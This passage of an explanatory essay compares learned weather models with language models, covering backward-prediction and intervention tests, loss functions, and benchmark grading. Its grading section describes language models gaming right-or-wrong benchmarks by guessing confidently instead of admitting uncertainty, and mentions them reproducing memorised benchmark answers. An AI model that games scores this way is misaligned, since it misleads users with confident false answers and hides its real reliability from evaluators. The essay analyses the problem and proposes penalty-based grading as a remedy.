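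To test the comparison with a video, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict the past. They kept the design, data and loss function used for forecasting but swapped the input and the target. On ERA5, the forecasting network remained skilful for 9.1 days ahead, and the backward network for 6.5 days back.

The second result should be almost physically impossible. Friction and mixing erase differences, much as heat spreads through a metal bar until nobody can tell where it was first applied. Tiny errors therefore grow very quickly when a numerical model runs backwards, and the calculation fails. The networks did not fail this way because their data omit many of the small motions in which differences disappear fastest. In the simple mathematical system, networks trained on complete data could not predict the past.

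Because a separate network made the backward predictions, their success mainly shows what the training data allow and isn't direct evidence of what GraphCast or Pangu-Weather has learned. The past was also consistently harder to predict than the future, an asymmetry that a plain video would not have. The difference was greatest in the tropics, where irreversible processes are strongest. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that learned models capture some of the atmosphere's dynamics, and cite other tests in support.

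Lassen and colleagues examined stratospheric dynamics more directly, using the Northern Annular Mode, a pattern of pressure differences between the Arctic and lower latitudes. In the stratosphere, this pattern reflects the strength of the winter winds that circle the pole. Large waves rising from below can weaken these winds and change the pattern over the following days.

The researchers chose 772 starting dates from the winters of 1979–80 to 2024–25 when the pattern was close to neutral, so its current value said little about its future. They searched ERA5 for earlier wind and wave conditions that predicted the pattern's later course. They then fixed those relations and checked whether forecasts from Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu reproduced them. Each model departed from ERA5 differently, and ordinary forecast errors didn't reveal the differences. The test is demanding for GraphCast,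 whose training gave the stratosphere little weight, so the result may not apply to the lower atmosphere.

### Three accounts of understanding

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "understanding", which people use for different abilities.

| Understanding as | What the system must do | Evidence from learned weather models |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Predict new cases correctly | Strong for large weather patterns, weaker for peak winds in cyclones |
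| Consistent structure | Produce results that fit together | Good at large scales, doubtful below a few hundred kilometres |
| Grasp of causes | Respond correctly when something changes | Mixed, from few tests |

If understanding means skill, the sceptic's argument is weak, because the benchmark score measures understanding directly. We would still need to know how widely the skill extends beyond the test.

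The weather case is most relevant to consistent structure. Pangu-Weather had competitive scores even though its forecasts were missing much of the rising air. Passing a consistency test doesn't prove that a model has consistent structure either, since smoothing alone can reduce the hydrostatic error.

Testing whether a model has learned causal relationships requires changing something and observing the response. Diggikar and colleagues did this by repeatedly replacing the temperatures in long forecasts with correct ones. Because of hydrostatic balance, this correction should also improve the forecast height of the 500 hPa surface. The error in that height fell by 66 to 82% in Aurora, depending on latitude, by 41 to 68% in Prithvi WxC and by 19 to 40% in the second version of FourCastNet. In GraphCast, it rose by 53 to 162% in three of the four latitude bands examined.

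GraphCast's ordinary forecasts have a smaller hydrostatic error than ERA5, so this evidence suggests that a model can produce temperatures and heights that are consistent with each other and still respond wrongly when one of them changes. The evidence is imperfect, because GraphCast's uncorrected run was already deteriorating by day 40 and the model was trained on forecasts of no more than three days.

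*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* describes an internal feature of GraphCast that corresponds to tropical cyclones. When researchers changed this feature, the hurricanes in the forecast changed in physically consistent ways.

None of these experiments fully separates causes from correlations. Temperature and height vary together throughout ERA5, so a network that had learned only their correlation could also pass the temperature test. A harder test would change an external influence on the climate, such as the amount of greenhouse gas, and check whether the model's climate responds correctly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite idealised experiments in which learned models with missing variables failed tests of this kind.

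Thorpe also asks that a model give the physical reasoning behind its forecast. The models discussed here produce only weather fields, so the weather case provides no evidence about the ability to explain. Language models can explain, but Mancoridis and colleagues found that they often define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

### Why language models don't blur their answers

Some published comparisons of weather models and language models focus on their design and training. In an interview with Imminent, Richard Turner, who leads research on AI weather prediction at the Alan Turing Institute, says that progress in the two fields is tightly connected and that many weather models use transformers. Ars Technica, in a passage reposted by Human Progress, compares learning the weather without built-in physics to learning a language without being taught its grammar. These similarities don't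 show whether the two kinds of model exploit weaknesses in their scores in the same way, because their training losses differ.

A language model first trains on log loss. For a text with words *w*₁ to *w<sub>n</sub>*, this is

$$-\ln p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

A language model's expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match those of the training text. If half of all similar texts continue with "north" and half with "south", the model should give each word a probability of 50%. Sampling then produces one of the two words, whereas a weather model trained on squared error would average equally likely and equally strong north and south winds and forecast no wind. A language model is therefore more like a learned ensemble than the early single-forecast models.

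Log loss also rewards a model for learning some relations that a cell-by-cell CRPS does not measure. Suppose a text describes two places, and exactly one of them always has a storm. A model that independently gives each place a 50% chance of a storm assigns each of the two possible true texts a probability of 25%, for a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. A model that has learned that exactly one place has a storm can assign each text 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The two models have the same CRPS when each cell is scored separately.

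But this reward applies only within one text. If half the training documents say that a bridge opened in 1931 and half say 1932, a well-trained model will give different dates in different conversations, each in a definite and fluent answer. This is one plausible source of the contradictions that consistency probes detect between separate answers. Developers then train the models on human ratings and automatic checks of answers, which can reduce such contradictions or add new ones.

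Language models may also reproduce benchmark answers from memory, because the questions and answers can appear in their training text. This shortcut is less available to weather models, which are usually tested on forecasts for years after the training period.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The way many language benchmarks grade answers is a closer parallel to smoothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess. A correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly, its expected score is *p* for a guess and 0 for admitting uncertainty, so it maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

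Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing any of the others correctly. If one model guesses on the remaining 40, it scores 70 on average and gives 30 wrong answers. If the other answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60 and gives no wrong answers. The benchmark ranks the less reliable model higher, even though it can't reliably answer any more questions.

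Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), and the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. The model that guesses now scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the model that abstains when uncertain still scores 60.

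Smoothing and guessing can both improve a model's score, but smoothing makes the output vaguer and guessing makes it more confident. Weather models smooth their forecasts because squared error penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong, while language models guess because right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for expressing uncertainty. Someone who expected language models to fail as weather models do would look for vague answers and miss the confident false ones.

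Guessing also can't explain every high score, because it can add many points on a multiple-choice test but almost none when the answer is a ten-digit number. A model that answers 99% of such questions correctly must have a reliable way of finding or recalling the answers. Even so, its score may not show how consistent it is, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were equally accurate but differed greatly in consistency.

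### Proofs that a computer has checked

In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics, and a proof checker verified some of the solutions. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. This evidence differs from a benchmark score because a lucky guess at the final answer doesn't make the steps valid, and a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written.

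A proof checker should reject every invalid proof, so when a proof passes, the likelihood ratio for its validity is limited only by errors in the checker. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant. A proof that passes is also strong evidence of mathematical skill and of consistency within that argument, since one contradiction among thousands of steps could make it fail. It is weaker evidence about how the same system would answer a reworded question on another subject.

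Weather forecasting has no equivalent. A learned model produces tomorrow's pressure map without steps that a checker could verify, and many forecasts would satisfy the physical laws that a tester can apply to the map.
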